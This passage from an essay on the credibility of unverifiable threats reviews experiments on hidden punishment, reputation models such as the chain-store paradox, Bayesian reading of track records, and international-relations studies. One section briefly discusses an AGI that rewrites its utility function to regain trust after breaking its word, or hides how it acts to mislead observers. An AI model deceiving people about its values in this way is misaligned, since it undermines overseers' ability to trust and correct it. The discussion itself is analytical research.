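Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, report an experiment in which some people never learned that they had been punished. A punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money by a number between 2 and 6. The trustee then returned nothing, a quarter or half of it to one of the two, while a computer decided how much to return to the other. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by twice the amount spent.

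In open rounds, the trustee would get a letter saying whether the punisher had reduced their payment, and by how much, but in hidden rounds they would get no letter. Trustees couldn't tell from the payment whether it had been reduced, because they didn't know how much money the others had entrusted to them or how much the computer had given back. Punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood the difference between open and hidden rounds.

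The 111 punishers, all men, spent more on punishing trustees who had returned nothing than on punishing fair ones, even in hidden rounds. They punished less when a computer had made the same unfair choice, so a dislike of unequal payoffs can't explain all of the hidden punishment. They also punished on behalf of the bystander, though less heavily than for themselves. But they punished unfair trustees more often, and spent more on it, in open rounds than in hidden ones.

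Hidden punishment also cost little. Each man made 54 decisions, and the experimenters picked one at random to pay out, so spending a franc in one round lowered his expected earnings by less than two hundredths of a franc. He may not have thought about it that way, though.

After the games, Crockett and colleagues had the men rate their motives on a five-point scale. Deterrence averaged 3.06 and retribution only 1.75. Men who rated deterrence highly increased their punishment more when the target would find out. But a man's rating of retribution was almost uncorrelated (0.017) with how much he spent on hidden punishment. The men were therefore unreliable in reporting retribution, the motive that matters most in an unverifiable threat, even though they had nothing to gain by lying. Someone making a threat does have something to gain, so their account of their motives is likely to be less reliable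 still.

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, studied what such punishers want. They analysed the choices of 805 people whose partners had assigned them at least 40 of 50 tedious tasks for equal pay. Each could, at no cost, cut the partner's surprise $1 bonus by 50 or 90 cents, or leave it alone. The partner did not know how large the bonus could have been. The larger cut never came with a message, but the researchers varied what they would tell the partner about the smaller one.

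| Message with the 50-cent cut | No cut | 50-cent cut | 90-cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| The bonus was reduced | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| It was reduced, and why | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| It was reduced, why, and that the partner did it | 32% | 34% | 34% |

In the first row, 63% of people cut their partner's bonus even though the partner would never know. When a smaller cut came with an explanation to the partner, some people chose it over the larger cut they would otherwise have made. Telling the partner only that the bonus was smaller, without saying why, made no significant difference.

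Molnar and colleagues report very little evidence of pure retribution, which seems to contradict the Zurich experiment, but the two groups define retribution differently. Molnar's group means wanting the offender to feel bad, while Crockett's group means wanting to reduce the offender's earnings, whether or not the offender knows about it. Both sets of results are what one would expect if many people will reduce an offender's earnings in secret but would prefer the offender to know why.

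A threatener with that preference would find an unseen punishment less satisfying than a visible one, so would give up less to inflict it. Not everyone has this preference. In a hypothetical version of the game, 23% of those who took away their partner's whole bonus chose to send no message, and one of them wrote that the partner did not deserve an explanation.

### Other people who might be watching

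A punishment hidden from its target may still have an audience. According to the review *Punishment*, Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien found in 2007 that people were more likely to punish someone for wronging a third person when others were observing them. They played the game only once, so punishing in front of an audience could not deter anyone in later rounds. In a more recent experiment by dos Santos and colleagues, people spent more on punishment when their future partners would hear about it. This made sense, because players cooperated more with partners who had a reputation for punishing. These punishers behaved at least partly like the reputational type.

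Concern for reputation might even explain the punishment people inflict in secret. *Does suffering suffice?* suggests that people may be following a rule of thumb that normally protects their reputation, even when their reputation is not at stake. Similarly, in Robert Frank's account of anger as a commitment, anger can outlast the conditions that made it useful.

If hidden punishment is a habit of this kind, it should fade as people get used to acting unobserved, whereas a taste for revenge need not fade. In Fudenberg and Pathak's experiment, people punished only slightly less in the second set of ten rounds than in the first, but twenty rounds in a laboratory may be too few to unlearn a lifelong habit.

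The researchers are also an audience. Participants in these experiments were anonymous to one another, but the software recorded every choice they made. An experimenter can hide a punishment from the target and the other players, but has to record it to count it. If being watched makes people punish more, they may punish less when no one is watching than they do in the laboratory.

### Whether people fear what they cannot see

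In the hidden version of Fudenberg and Pathak's experiment, players went ten rounds without finding out whether anyone had punished them. They still contributed 60% to 65% of their tokens throughout, compared with 35% to 45% in the ordinary version. Fudenberg and Pathak report in a footnote that Vyrastekova, Funaki and Takeuchi had seen the same effect in groups that stayed together.

The players' fear was justified. A player gained 0.6 tokens by keeping a token instead of contributing it, because a contributed token returned only 0.4. Fudenberg and Pathak estimate that players in the hidden version received about 0.43 punishment points for each token they fell short of the rest of the group, which removed about 1.3 tokens. Their estimate for the ordinary version is about 0.17 points, which removed about 0.5 tokens, slightly less than the 0.6 gained by keeping the token.

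Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, found that the threat of punishment can also fail. 96 people played a similar game in fixed groups, and in some groups a ball drawn from a bingo cage decided whether that round's punishments took effect. The threat still raised contributions and kept them high when punishments took effect 80% of the time, but not when they took effect only 20% of the time.

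The size of the penalties players would have needed helps explain this. As before, a contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to the contributor and each punishment point removed three, so players gained by keeping a token unless doing so drew enough points to remove 0.6 tokens on average. That took 0.2 points when enforcement was certain, 0.25 when it was 80% likely, and a whole point when it was 20% likely. Players did assign heavier punishments to low contributors when enforcement was rare, which was easy because they paid only for punishments that took effect.

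Sousa concludes that people fear punishment only if others use it. But in Fudenberg and Pathak's hidden version, players feared punishments they hadn't seen anyone use. This may be because Sousa's players knew that most punishments would be cancelled, while Fudenberg and Pathak's knew that every punishment would eventually reduce someone's earnings. If so, people respond mainly to how likely a punishment is to be carried out, and seeing punishments matters because it helps them estimate that likelihood. The experimenters announced the odds in Sousa's game, but the target of an unverifiable threat has to guess them.

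Visible punishments seem to make people more afraid of hidden ones. In a third condition, Glöckner and colleagues let players use both kinds, with the same limit on total punishment points. Contributions were higher than with either kind alone. Each visible point raised the target's next contribution by an average of 2.12 tokens, compared with 0.67 when players could punish only visibly. Players also assigned fewer points in total, an average of 0.40 visible and 0.28 hidden, though the drop was not significant in a cautious comparison of group averages.

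People who received visible points in one round tended to receive hidden ones in the next. Glöckner and colleagues think that players used visible punishment as a warning and turned to hidden punishment if the offender didn't improve. Alice, by contrast, might destroy some of Bob's money in front of him and then skip the part he can't see. With humans, a small visible punishment may be some evidence that hidden ones will follow. But the visible and hidden points could have come from different group members, so the pattern doesn't prove that individual punishers carried on in secret.

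### Threats that make the threatener angry

Experiments on stated threats are less common, and Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013) ran one of the few. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), an unfinished draft, combines a new experiment with a theory of why people might carry out a threat that has failed. In the theory, making a threat can change what the threatener wants.

The theory treats frustration as a gap between expectation and reality. A player's frustration is the payoff they expected before the other player moved, minus the best payoff they can still expect afterwards, or zero if nothing has been lost. The player then maximises

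own payoff - *θ* × frustration × the other player's payoff,

where *θ* measures how strongly frustration makes this player want to hurt the other. Players with no frustration, or with a *θ* of zero, care only about their own payoff.

Suppose the first player can either share $20, keeping $7 and giving the second player $13, or grab $17 and leave him $3. If she grabs, he can accept the $3 or punish her by reducing both payoffs to zero. If he had expected her to grab, he is not frustrated and takes the $3. But if he had expected her to share, his best remaining payoff is $10 lower than he expected. Accepting is worth 3 - *θ* × 10 × 17 to him and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if *θ* is above 3/170, or about 0.018.

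Making a threat can make a person more likely to carry it out. Suppose a man threatens to punish a woman if she doesn't share. If he knows that she believes him, he expects her to share. If she then doesn't, his frustration gives him a reason to punish her that he wouldn't have had if he had kept quiet. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the threat becomes self-committing, but it isn't self-signaling, because a man who never gets angry would also want her to believe it.

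The same formula applies to the running example, in which punishing lowers the threatener's payoff by 4 and the target's by 50. A threatener that was sure of compliance expected 10, and the best it can get after a refusal is 0, so its frustration is 10. Punishing is then worth -4 + 500*θ* to it, so it prefers punishing to doing nothing if *θ* is above 0.008. If it had expected a payoff of only 1, because it thought the target would probably refuse, *θ* would have to be above 0.08. A threatener of this kind is therefore most likely to punish when it did not expect a refusal.

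The formula depends on what the threatener expected and what the target loses, not on whether anyone sees the punishment. An angry threatener that had been sure a gullible target would comply could therefore punish it even if no one saw. The target's gullibility gives an updateless reasoner no such reason to punish.

### How often people kept their threats

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the theory on 294 people in visible games like the one above. Grabbing always moved $10 from the second player to the first. In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first a message in their own words, and just over half of the messages contained a threat.

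In the simpler of two versions of the game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% of the time after any other message. When first players grabbed, second players punished them 43% of the time after threatening to and 18% of the time after sending another message. People therefore carried out failed threats much more often than backward induction predicts, but still less than half the time.

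Making the threats may not have caused the extra punishment. Across both versions, second players punished about 30% of grabs whether or not the session allowed messages. People who described themselves as more willing to punish unfair treatment also sent more threats, so a threat may partly reflect an existing inclination to punish. Dufwenberg and colleagues also found the link between threats and punishment when they compared the same person's choices, but people might make threats in the rounds when they already feel ready to punish.

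Before each game, second players also stated how likely they were to punish a grab, which shows their intentions even in games where nobody grabbed. In the simpler version, the average was 38% without messages and 45% with them. First players' average estimate of the same probability rose much more, from 41% to 60%. Allowing messages made first players overestimate the likelihood of punishment, which they judged fairly well without messages.

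This error could affect a first player's decision. Suppose sharing gives her $7, and grabbing gives her $17 if he accepts and nothing if he rejects. She breaks even when her credence that he will reject is 10/17, or about 0.59, so she should share at a credence of 0.60 but grab at 0.45.

Second players punished much less often when it meant giving up more money. The table gives the results for the simpler version.

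| Second player gives up | First player loses | Punished without messages | Punished with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $19 | 65% | 50% |
| $2 | $18 | 48% | 50% |
| $3 | $17 | 38% | 31% |
| $4 | $16 | 23% | 24% |
| $5 | $15 | 8% | 20% |

Price may not be the only reason for the decline. A first player who leaves $5 has also been less greedy than one who leaves $1, so second players may have been less angry. Still, punishment fell sharply when second players had to give up just a few dollars more.

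### From small fines to extreme threats

Fudenberg and Pathak's players gave up 3 cents to remove 9 cents from someone else. Carrying out an extreme threat may require a far greater sacrifice, and the decline in punishment in Dufwenberg's games suggests that many people would not make it. A very rich or powerful threatener might lose as little by inflicting a terrible punishment as those players lost by removing a few cents. In that case, the experiments give less reason to expect it to hold back, but they also can't show that it would punish, because the severity of the punishment may matter as well as the sacrifice. For example, someone who would secretly cut a stranger's bonus by 90 cents might refuse to torture the stranger even if they would lose nothing by doing it.

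Most of these experiments also differ from extortion in that people punished someone who had taken advantage of others. Even in Dufwenberg's games, most threats were to punish the first player for taking nearly all the money. A target that refuses an extortionist's demand has usually done nothing unfair, and Crockett's punishers spent less when they had no unfair decision to punish. An extortionist may still feel wronged by a refusal, particularly if it was confident that the target would give in, but these experiments don't measure how often that happens or how angry the extortionist becomes.

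Some people punish in secret, and some carry out threats that have failed, so it is unreasonable to treat an unseen punishment by a human threatener as impossible. The results show only that a mind can have such motives, not that other kinds of agent do. Human anger has a particular evolutionary history, and an agent that doesn't share it may have nothing like *θ*. If its *θ* is zero, frustration gives it no reason to punish, however confidently it expected compliance.

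## What a track record shows about an unverifiable threat

The experiments show that some people punish in secret, but a target needs to know whether one particular threatener would. It may be able to check that threatener's track record, which is the past conduct others have observed. Ten public punishments may be good evidence that the threatener will punish an eleventh refusal, depending on why it punished the first ten targets and whether it would have the same reason when nobody is watching.

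### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Reinhard Selten, who also proposed subgame perfection, published a puzzle about a chain with shops in many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war in which both lose money. Sharing is better for the chain in that town, but most people would expect it to fight the early rivals to scare off the later ones.

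Backward induction gives a different answer. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival there enters whatever has happened before. A price war in the second-to-last town therefore can't influence the last rival, so the chain shares the market in that town too, and so on back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this is odd, because even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still confidently expect it to share. Everybody already knows the chain's payoffs for certain, so they can't learn anything from its past conduct.

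The running example has the same structure, with compliance in place of staying out and punishment in place of a price war. If a threatener meets 100 targets in turn, and they all know that it loses 4 by punishing, all 100 refuse and it punishes none of them.

### A small chance of commitment

A slight doubt about the threatener's motives is enough to change this. In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the rivals think the chain may be a "strong" type that gains by fighting. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, developed independently, they think it may follow a simple rule, such as always fighting. Both models give the same kind of result, and the running example fits the Kreps and Wilson version exactly.

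Suppose a threatener has two targets left, and each initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the threatener is committed, meaning that it always punishes. An uncommitted threatener loses 4 by punishing, so it won't punish the last target. The last target therefore complies only if it now thinks the chance of commitment is at least 20%.

If the second-to-last target refuses, an uncommitted threatener has to decide whether to punish it. If uncommitted threateners never punished at this point, the last target would take a punishment as proof of commitment and comply. An uncommitted threatener could then gain 10 by giving up 4, so it would want to punish. But if uncommitted threateners always punished, the last target would learn nothing from a punishment, so its credence would stay at 0.1 and it would refuse. The threatener would have given up 4 and gained nothing.

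In equilibrium, an uncommitted threatener punishes with probability 4/9. The overall probability of punishment is 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5, so if the last target sees a punishment, its credence in commitment rises to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. At that credence it is indifferent between complying and refusing, and it complies with probability 0.4. This gives the threatener an average gain of 4, which equals what it lost by punishing.

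The second-to-last target can work out that refusing carries a 0.5 probability of punishment. This is far above the break-even credence of 0.2, so the target complies, even though it thinks only one threatener in ten is committed.

When more targets are to come, an even smaller doubt is enough to make a target comply. A target complies if its credence in commitment is above 0.2 to the power *n*, where *n* is the number of targets left, including itself. In a series of 100 targets, the first 99 comply if they start with a credence of 0.1, the first 98 if they start with 0.01, and the first 92 if they start with one in a million.

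A threatener that would be a bluffer in a single encounter thus becomes a reputational type when later targets are watching. It has to punish consistently, because a committed type always punishes, and a single visibly unpunished refusal shows that it isn't committed. All later targets then refuse. If 50 targets remain, not punishing a refusal saves the threatener 4 but could lose it nearly 500.

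Kreps and Wilson admit that part of this is an assumption. Early in the series, both types would punish, so a failure to punish should never happen, and probability theory doesn't determine what targets should conclude if it does. Kreps and Wilson assume that targets treat it as proof of weakness and never reconsider. The argument would also work with a less drastic conclusion, as long as credence fell far enough to make punishing worthwhile.

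In these models, the threatener rarely has to carry out its threat. Milgrom and Roberts find that as the initial doubt approaches zero, so does the probability of a price war, but the threat of one can still deter. A feared threatener's record may therefore consist almost entirely of targets that complied. Such a record is no evidence that it would follow through, because a threat isn't tested when the target complies.

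Targets can build reputations as well. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson study a single rival that can enter repeatedly and whose payoffs the chain doesn't know for certain. The rival now wants to seem like the sort that never gives up. Both sides may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will stop first.

### How many refusals it takes

These equilibria require a lot of calculation, but a simpler argument gives a similar result. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain that the other players can't keep being surprised forever by someone who always acts like a committed type. In the running example, a target refuses only if it thinks the probability of punishment is below 0.2. A committed type punishes for certain, so a punishment after a refusal must multiply the credence that the threatener is committed by at least five. Starting from 0.01, that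 credence rises to at least 0.05 after the first punishment and at least 0.25 after the second, which is above 0.2, so later targets comply. A threatener that punishes every time will therefore meet at most two refusals, however uncommitted threateners behave.

The argument depends on later targets seeing the punishments. If they don't, their credence doesn't grow, and the threatener still loses 4 each time it punishes.

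It also depends on the initial 0.01 having some basis. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that the firm might have bound itself beforehand, for instance by hiring managers under contracts that reward them for fighting. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) find that a rational firm would not choose to do this if its rivals couldn't see the arrangement.

A firm that secretly binds itself to fight in some towns gains nothing from the last of those fights. An unbound firm would share the market in that town, since no later rival expects a fight. But it would have acted like the bound firm in every earlier town, so the rival has learned nothing, still thinks a bound firm is unlikely, and enters. The bound firm would have done better to leave this fight out of its plan, and the same reasoning then applies to the fight before it. Adolph and Wolfstetter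 get the same result when rivals receive a nearly perfect report of the plan, because the rivals attribute any surprising report to error. Their proof excludes plans that involve chance, which they acknowledge might restore some of the value of commitment.

So a target shouldn't believe in a committed type merely because a clever threatener might have bound itself in secret. The result doesn't rule out a threatener that wants to punish for its own sake and didn't adopt that motive by calculating what targets would believe.

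### When conduct is only partly visible

Most conduct is only partly public. Later targets may hear rumours, or see damage that could have had another cause. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, consider a patient player whose opponents see only imperfect evidence like this. If the evidence statistically identifies what the player does, the player can typically expect a payoff almost as high as it would get by publicly committing to a strategy.

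Evidence identifies an action if no other way of acting would produce the same signals with the same frequencies. Suppose a punishment leaves visible damage 60% of the time, and similar damage appears by accident 20% of the time when there is no punishment. One damaged building proves little, but after 100 refusals, a threatener that always punishes should have left about 60 damaged buildings, compared with about 20 for one that never does. Even a small difference in frequency would eventually show, but it would take more refusals.

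An unseen punishment produces the same evidence as no punishment, so it fails this condition. However many past refusals a target hears of, it has no more reason than before to think that the threatener punished any of them.

Partial visibility also makes a false reputation harder to keep. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when others observe a player's actions imperfectly, the player can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would be against its interests in a single encounter, and the others eventually learn what kind of player it is.

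This happens because a single lapse does little damage to a good reputation. Suppose targets have a credence of 0.95 that a threatener is committed, and think that even an uncommitted one punishes 98% of the time at this stage. A punishment leaves evidence 80% of the time, and similar evidence appears 30% of the time without one. If the threatener skips a punishment and no evidence appears, the credence falls only from 0.95 to about 0.948. The threatener has saved 4 and lost almost no reputation, so it has reason to do it again. Over a long series, the lapses produce a visible shortage of evidence, and the threatener loses its reputation. If everyone could see its conduct perfectly, the first lapse would expose it, so it might never risk one.

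This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's. They show how well a very patient player does on average from the start, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix the player's patience and study what eventually happens. A threatener may therefore profit from a false reputation for a long time before losing it.

Two assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to threats. Cripps and colleagues assume that the player's type never changes, and they suggest that a lasting reputation requires some process that keeps renewing uncertainty about that type. They also assume that evidence keeps arriving whatever the other side does. But when a target complies with a threat, nobody learns whether it would have been carried out. A threatener could therefore keep a false reputation indefinitely if nobody refuses it, or if nobody would see its punishments.

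### What one quiet refusal shows

A target often knows only that somebody refused the threatener in the past and that no punishment came to light. Bayes' theorem shows how much this should lower the target's credence that the threatener is committed to punishing. Suppose that credence starts at 0.3, that a committed threatener carries out its punishments 90% of the time, and that any other threatener is bluffing and never punishes.

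If everyone would have seen a punishment, a committed type had only a 10% chance of leaving the refusal visibly unpunished, and a bluffer was certain to. The target's new credence in commitment is

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04.

If people see only half of all punishments, a committed type leaves no visible trace 55% of the time, because it fails to punish in 10% of cases and punishes unseen in another 45%. Seeing no punishment then lowers the credence that the agent is committed from 0.3 to 0.165/0.865, or about 0.19. If nobody ever sees the punishments, neither type leaves a visible trace, and the credence stays at 0.3.

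A committed type carries out its threat only 90% of the time, so the target takes 90% of its credence that the threatener is committed and compares the result with its break-even credence of 0.2.

| Share of punishments that people see | Credence in commitment | Credence in follow-through | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.04 | 0.04 | Refuse |
| Half | 0.19 | 0.17 | Refuse |
| None | 0.30 | 0.27 | Comply |

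At the start, the target sees a 27% chance that the threat will be carried out, and would comply. One refusal with no visible punishment is enough to change its mind if people would see more than about 37% of punishments. If they would see only one in ten, it takes five such refusals, and if they would see none, no number is enough.

The lack of any known punishment therefore hurts the credibility of a threatener that burns down houses, but not of one that claims to punish people in an inaccessible simulation. The second threatener can't gain credibility from its record either. The target keeps the credence it had before it looked, which in this example was high enough for it to comply. If it had started at 0.2 instead of 0.3, its credence in follow-through would have been 0.18, and it would have refused.

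### Public punishment and private commitment

An agent that punishes in public is not a bluffer, but it could be either a committed type or a reputational type, since both punish in public. Suppose that, before seeing any punishment, the target assigns a probability of 0.1 to a committed type, 0.3 to a reputational type and 0.6 to a bluffer. For simplicity, assume each type always acts in character.

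| What the target learns | Committed | Reputational | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| It punished a refusal in public | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| It punished a refusal when it was sure nobody would know | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It left a refusal unpunished when it was sure nobody would know | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

After one public punishment, the target can be certain that the threatener would punish it in public again. Its credence that the threatener would carry out an unseen punishment is only 0.25. That is still above 0.2, so the target should now comply with a threat it should have ignored before the public punishment. If even committed types followed through only 90% of the time, its credence would be about 0.23 and it would still comply.

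Committed and reputational types both carry out public punishments, so further punishments, even a hundred, leave the odds at three to one against commitment. The target's view of how common the two types are therefore limits how much any public record can raise its credence that the threatener is committed. If reputational types were five times as common as committed ones, that credence could never rise above 1/6, and the target should refuse an unverifiable threat even from the most reliable public punisher.

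The Kreps and Wilson model gives a reason to expect reputational types to be common, because a threatener that will face many more targets has a strong incentive to punish in public, whatever its private feelings. If a threatener labelled as a bluffer (probability 0.6) would also have punished in front of such an audience, the first public punishment leaves the credence in commitment at 0.1. Public punishments are more informative when the threatener had little to gain from them, for instance because it was about to retire.

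The last two rows of the table require evidence that the threatener didn't expect anyone to have. A former employee might reveal a secret punishment, or an investigator might find a prisoner everyone thought had gone free. A discovery like this is much better evidence of commitment than a public display, so a threatener has a reason to stage one. The target therefore has to consider whether the threatener really meant to keep the punishment secret.

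A threatener that knows secrets sometimes get out may punish in secret to be safe. For example, a threatener with 50 targets still to come could lose 500 if people learned that it had let a refusal pass. Even a 1% chance of discovery lowers its expected payoff by 5, which is more than the 4 it loses by punishing. A reputational type can therefore punish even when its choice is almost certain to stay secret, but it loses this motive if the truth can never come out.

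### Records made of reports

A record of unseen punishments can consist only of what people say about them. In *Making an Example*, Cimpeanu and Han (2020) simulate a population in which some punishers give up extra payoff to advertise what they have done. In one set of examples, a punisher gives up 1 unit of payoff to take 3 from someone who failed to cooperate, and another 1 to tell everyone about it. Some of the uncooperative players respond by cooperating with that punisher. Advertising helps cooperation to spread, even when it requires a large sacrifice. But no strategy in the model advertises a punishment that never took place. If punishments were unseen, someone could inspire the same fear by falsely advertising one, giving up 1 unit instead of 2.

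Earlier targets may be better witnesses, since some know that they refused and nothing noticeable happened. But a threatener can also pressure witnesses. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) describes how sellers in the early days of eBay threatened to give bad reviews to buyers who complained. Some Airbnb hosts changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and then wrote scathing reviews of those who asked for refunds. The public record made these sellers and hosts look better than they were.

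In Barron and Guo's model, a series of workers each deal once with the same employer, and each can tell later workers whether the employer paid. These reports are meant to make the employer pay honest workers. But a worker can also do nothing and demand wages by threatening to send a bad report. The employer pays to avoid the report, just as it would have paid an honest worker, so in equilibrium nobody works. The basic model assumes that workers carry out their threats, which is easier to believe of a bad review than of a punishment that also harms the punisher.

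A threatener could use the same method to hide its failures. If a target refused and went unpunished, the threatener could tell it to say nothing, or to claim that it had suffered. A target that hears only from people within the threatener's reach should therefore give less weight to their reports of punishment, and to the lack of reports from people who refused and went unpunished.

### Conduct that does not fit the threat

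Past behaviour can also make a threat less credible, most plainly when someone refused and visibly went unpunished. An exposed bluff is worse for the threatener because it also casts doubt on its other claims. If it says it has secretly punished ten people and one of them turns out to be unharmed, the target has little reason to believe it punished the other nine.

Everyday decisions can also be revealing. As before, a threatener that assigned a disutility of 1,000 to a refusal would give up about 10, rather than 0.1, to make compliance one percentage point more likely. If it could have achieved this by giving up 1 to send a reminder before the deadline, it would almost certainly have done so. A target that received no reminder should therefore lower its credence in the threatener's claim to have that disutility. If its credence was 0.5, and it thinks that 5% of agents with that disutility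 would have neglected the reminder, compared with 90% of others, its credence should fall to about 0.05.

Other conduct can also count against the claim. The threatener may have lowered its demand as soon as somebody objected, made demands of people who were obviously going to refuse, or spent heavily on comforts while neglecting cheap precautions. A utility function that ranks refusal as the worst outcome would affect nearly everything an agent does, so there are many chances to observe behavior that doesn't fit it.

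But this evidence is mainly about how much the threatener hates refusal, and hating refusal doesn't make an agent punish it. An agent could exaggerate its suffering and still have a modest taste for revenge, strong enough to make it follow through. The more the target's credence in punishment rested on what the threatener said about its feelings, the more that credence should fall.

Neglecting the means of punishment is more directly relevant. An agent that hated to leave a refusal unpunished would keep track of who had refused, make sure it could still reach them, and set aside the resources to punish them. One that keeps no list, or lets its equipment rust, probably doesn't care much about punishing. Careful preparation is weaker evidence that an agent does care, because a bluffer that expects an inspection can prepare for it with little effort.

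### Whether the threatener has changed

The threatener can reply that it used to be lenient and is now different. People do harden, and organisations get new leaders. Suppose there is a probability *h* that the threatener has changed so completely that its old record is irrelevant, and the target should go back to its original credence of 0.3. In the earlier example, one visibly unpunished refusal had reduced the credence in follow-through to about 0.04, compared with 0.27 at the start. The new credence is a mixture of the two,

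0.04(1 - *h*) + 0.27*h*,

which reaches 0.2 only when *h* is about 0.7. The target should disregard the failure only if it thinks that such a change is more likely than not by a wide margin. It should also remember that a bluffer would claim to have changed.

The same doubt weakens the evidence from a record of punishment. A public punishment raised the target's credence that the threatener is a committed type from 0.1 to 0.25, but if there is an even chance that the threatener has since become a different agent, the credence rises only to 0.175. The target should then refuse an unverifiable threat that it would otherwise have obeyed.

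An agent that can rewrite its own values has a less informative track record than a person. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities or better. An AGI that publicly broke its word could then change its utility function so that others would trust it again. It would therefore lose less by breaking its word, and others would have less reason to expect concern for its reputation to keep it honest. They might also ask why it hadn't already made itself trustworthy. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that compels the speaker to tell the truth. If such a spell existed, people would be suspicious of anyone who declined to cast it.

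They also think that an AGI might reveal its utility function through its actions, just as people often reveal what they want even when they try to hide it. It could mislead observers by acting against its own interests, but it would lose something each time. An agent spread over many light-years would find it especially hard to coordinate the deception. This gives a target some hope of learning about a threatener from its ordinary conduct. But the threatener would need to hide only how it acts after a refusal that nobody else will ever hear about.

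### What behaviour can reveal about preferences

A deeper objection is that behaviour never proves what an agent wants. The threatener that didn't send a reminder may have hated being refused but forgotten to send one, or wrongly believed that reminders annoy people, or been too frightened to think clearly. Stuart Armstrong, who devised the boxed AI thought experiment, and Sören Mindermann formalised this problem in a 2018 paper, *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*.

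Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a combination of a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Many combinations produce the same actions, and the actions are all that observers see. The agent might be perfectly rational and want exactly what it does. It might be perfectly irrational, always picking the worst option by its own standards, and want the opposite. Or it might want nothing and act from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the strange combinations are about as simple as any other explanation of the behaviour, so observers can't rule them all out as too complicated. To work out what the agent wants, observers need further assumptions about how it reasons, and they can't get these by watching it for longer.

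What the threatener really wants matters less to a target than it may seem. If the target knew what the threatener would do in every situation, it would know whether the threatener punishes unseen, without having to settle what it really wants. The target's difficulty is that it has seen the threatener's behaviour only in some situations.

Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, calls this difficulty weak identifiability. Two models of an agent are weakly identifiable if they make such similar predictions about the available evidence that telling them apart would take a great deal of data. Their predictions may still differ for a situation that hasn't come up yet. Clifton thinks this could lead agents into serious conflict, for instance if one mistakes a sincere threat for a bluff. The committed and reputational types are an extreme case because they behave differently only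 in private.

The target can use background knowledge to choose between such models. If the threatener is human, the target knows that people get angry, that anger often outlasts its usefulness, and that few people would ruin themselves for revenge. If the threatener is an unfamiliar kind of agent, the target knows much less. But the objection doesn't help the threatener much, because it can at most persuade the target that a lenient record is ambiguous. The target's credence would then move back towards its earlier level, but not above it.

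### What states learn from each other's past

Governments have often fought to protect their reputations, because they believed that backing down once would invite further challenges. Political scientists disagree about whether they were right to.

Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that governments don't read each other's records in the way the theory requires. He drew on psychological research into how people explain behaviour and on diplomatic records from three crises before the First World War, over Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia in 1908–09 and Morocco again in 1911. On his account, people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. Adversaries can therefore gain a reputation for resolve by standing firm, but they rarely get one for weakness when they back down, because others assume they had no choice.

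Daryl Press was even more sceptical in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He examined whether leaders judged threats by the adversary's past actions or by its present power and interests, using cases from before the Second World War, the Berlin crises of 1958–61 and the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the West to leave Berlin and let them pass. If past actions mattered most, his threats should have become less credible, but Press found that American and British officials took them more seriously over time, as Soviet nuclear power grew.

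In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo defended the view that reputation matters. They pointed out that case studies of crises may miss its effects, because challengers will mostly leave a state alone if it has a reputation for standing firm, and the crisis never happens. They therefore used statistical data on disputes between many countries over a long period. They found that countries that had backed down were more likely to be challenged later than countries that had stood firm.

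These findings are more compatible than they seem. Leaders in the middle of a crisis have fresh information about troops and interests, which may outweigh the other side's track record. Leaders deciding whether to start a crisis have less of that information, so they may rely more on the record. The statistical evidence covers far more cases than Press and Mercer could study, but it can't show what leaders were thinking. Countries that back down may also share some weakness that itself invites challenges, and statistical controls may not fully account for it.

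In each of these studies, other governments could see whether a state had stood firm. When nobody can see that, there is no record of the kind Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found to matter. Press's approach is more useful to the target, who can still assess the threatener's current power and the interest it would have in punishing after a refusal. If the punishment would be unseen, that interest has to come from something like a desire for revenge or a strong aversion to breaking its word.

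Mercer's account suggests that targets who have watched a threatener punish others in public may tend to attribute the punishment to its character and overlook its desire to impress an audience. They may then mistake a reputational type for a committed one, and expect it to be just as ruthless when nobody can see.

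## How much weight the target should give the threat

A target that has studied the threatener's motives and track record has some credence in follow-through, but it still has to choose. Let *H* be the target's loss from the punishment, *C* its loss from complying, *p* the probability of punishment if it refuses, and *r* the probability of punishment if it complies. Complying is the better choice when

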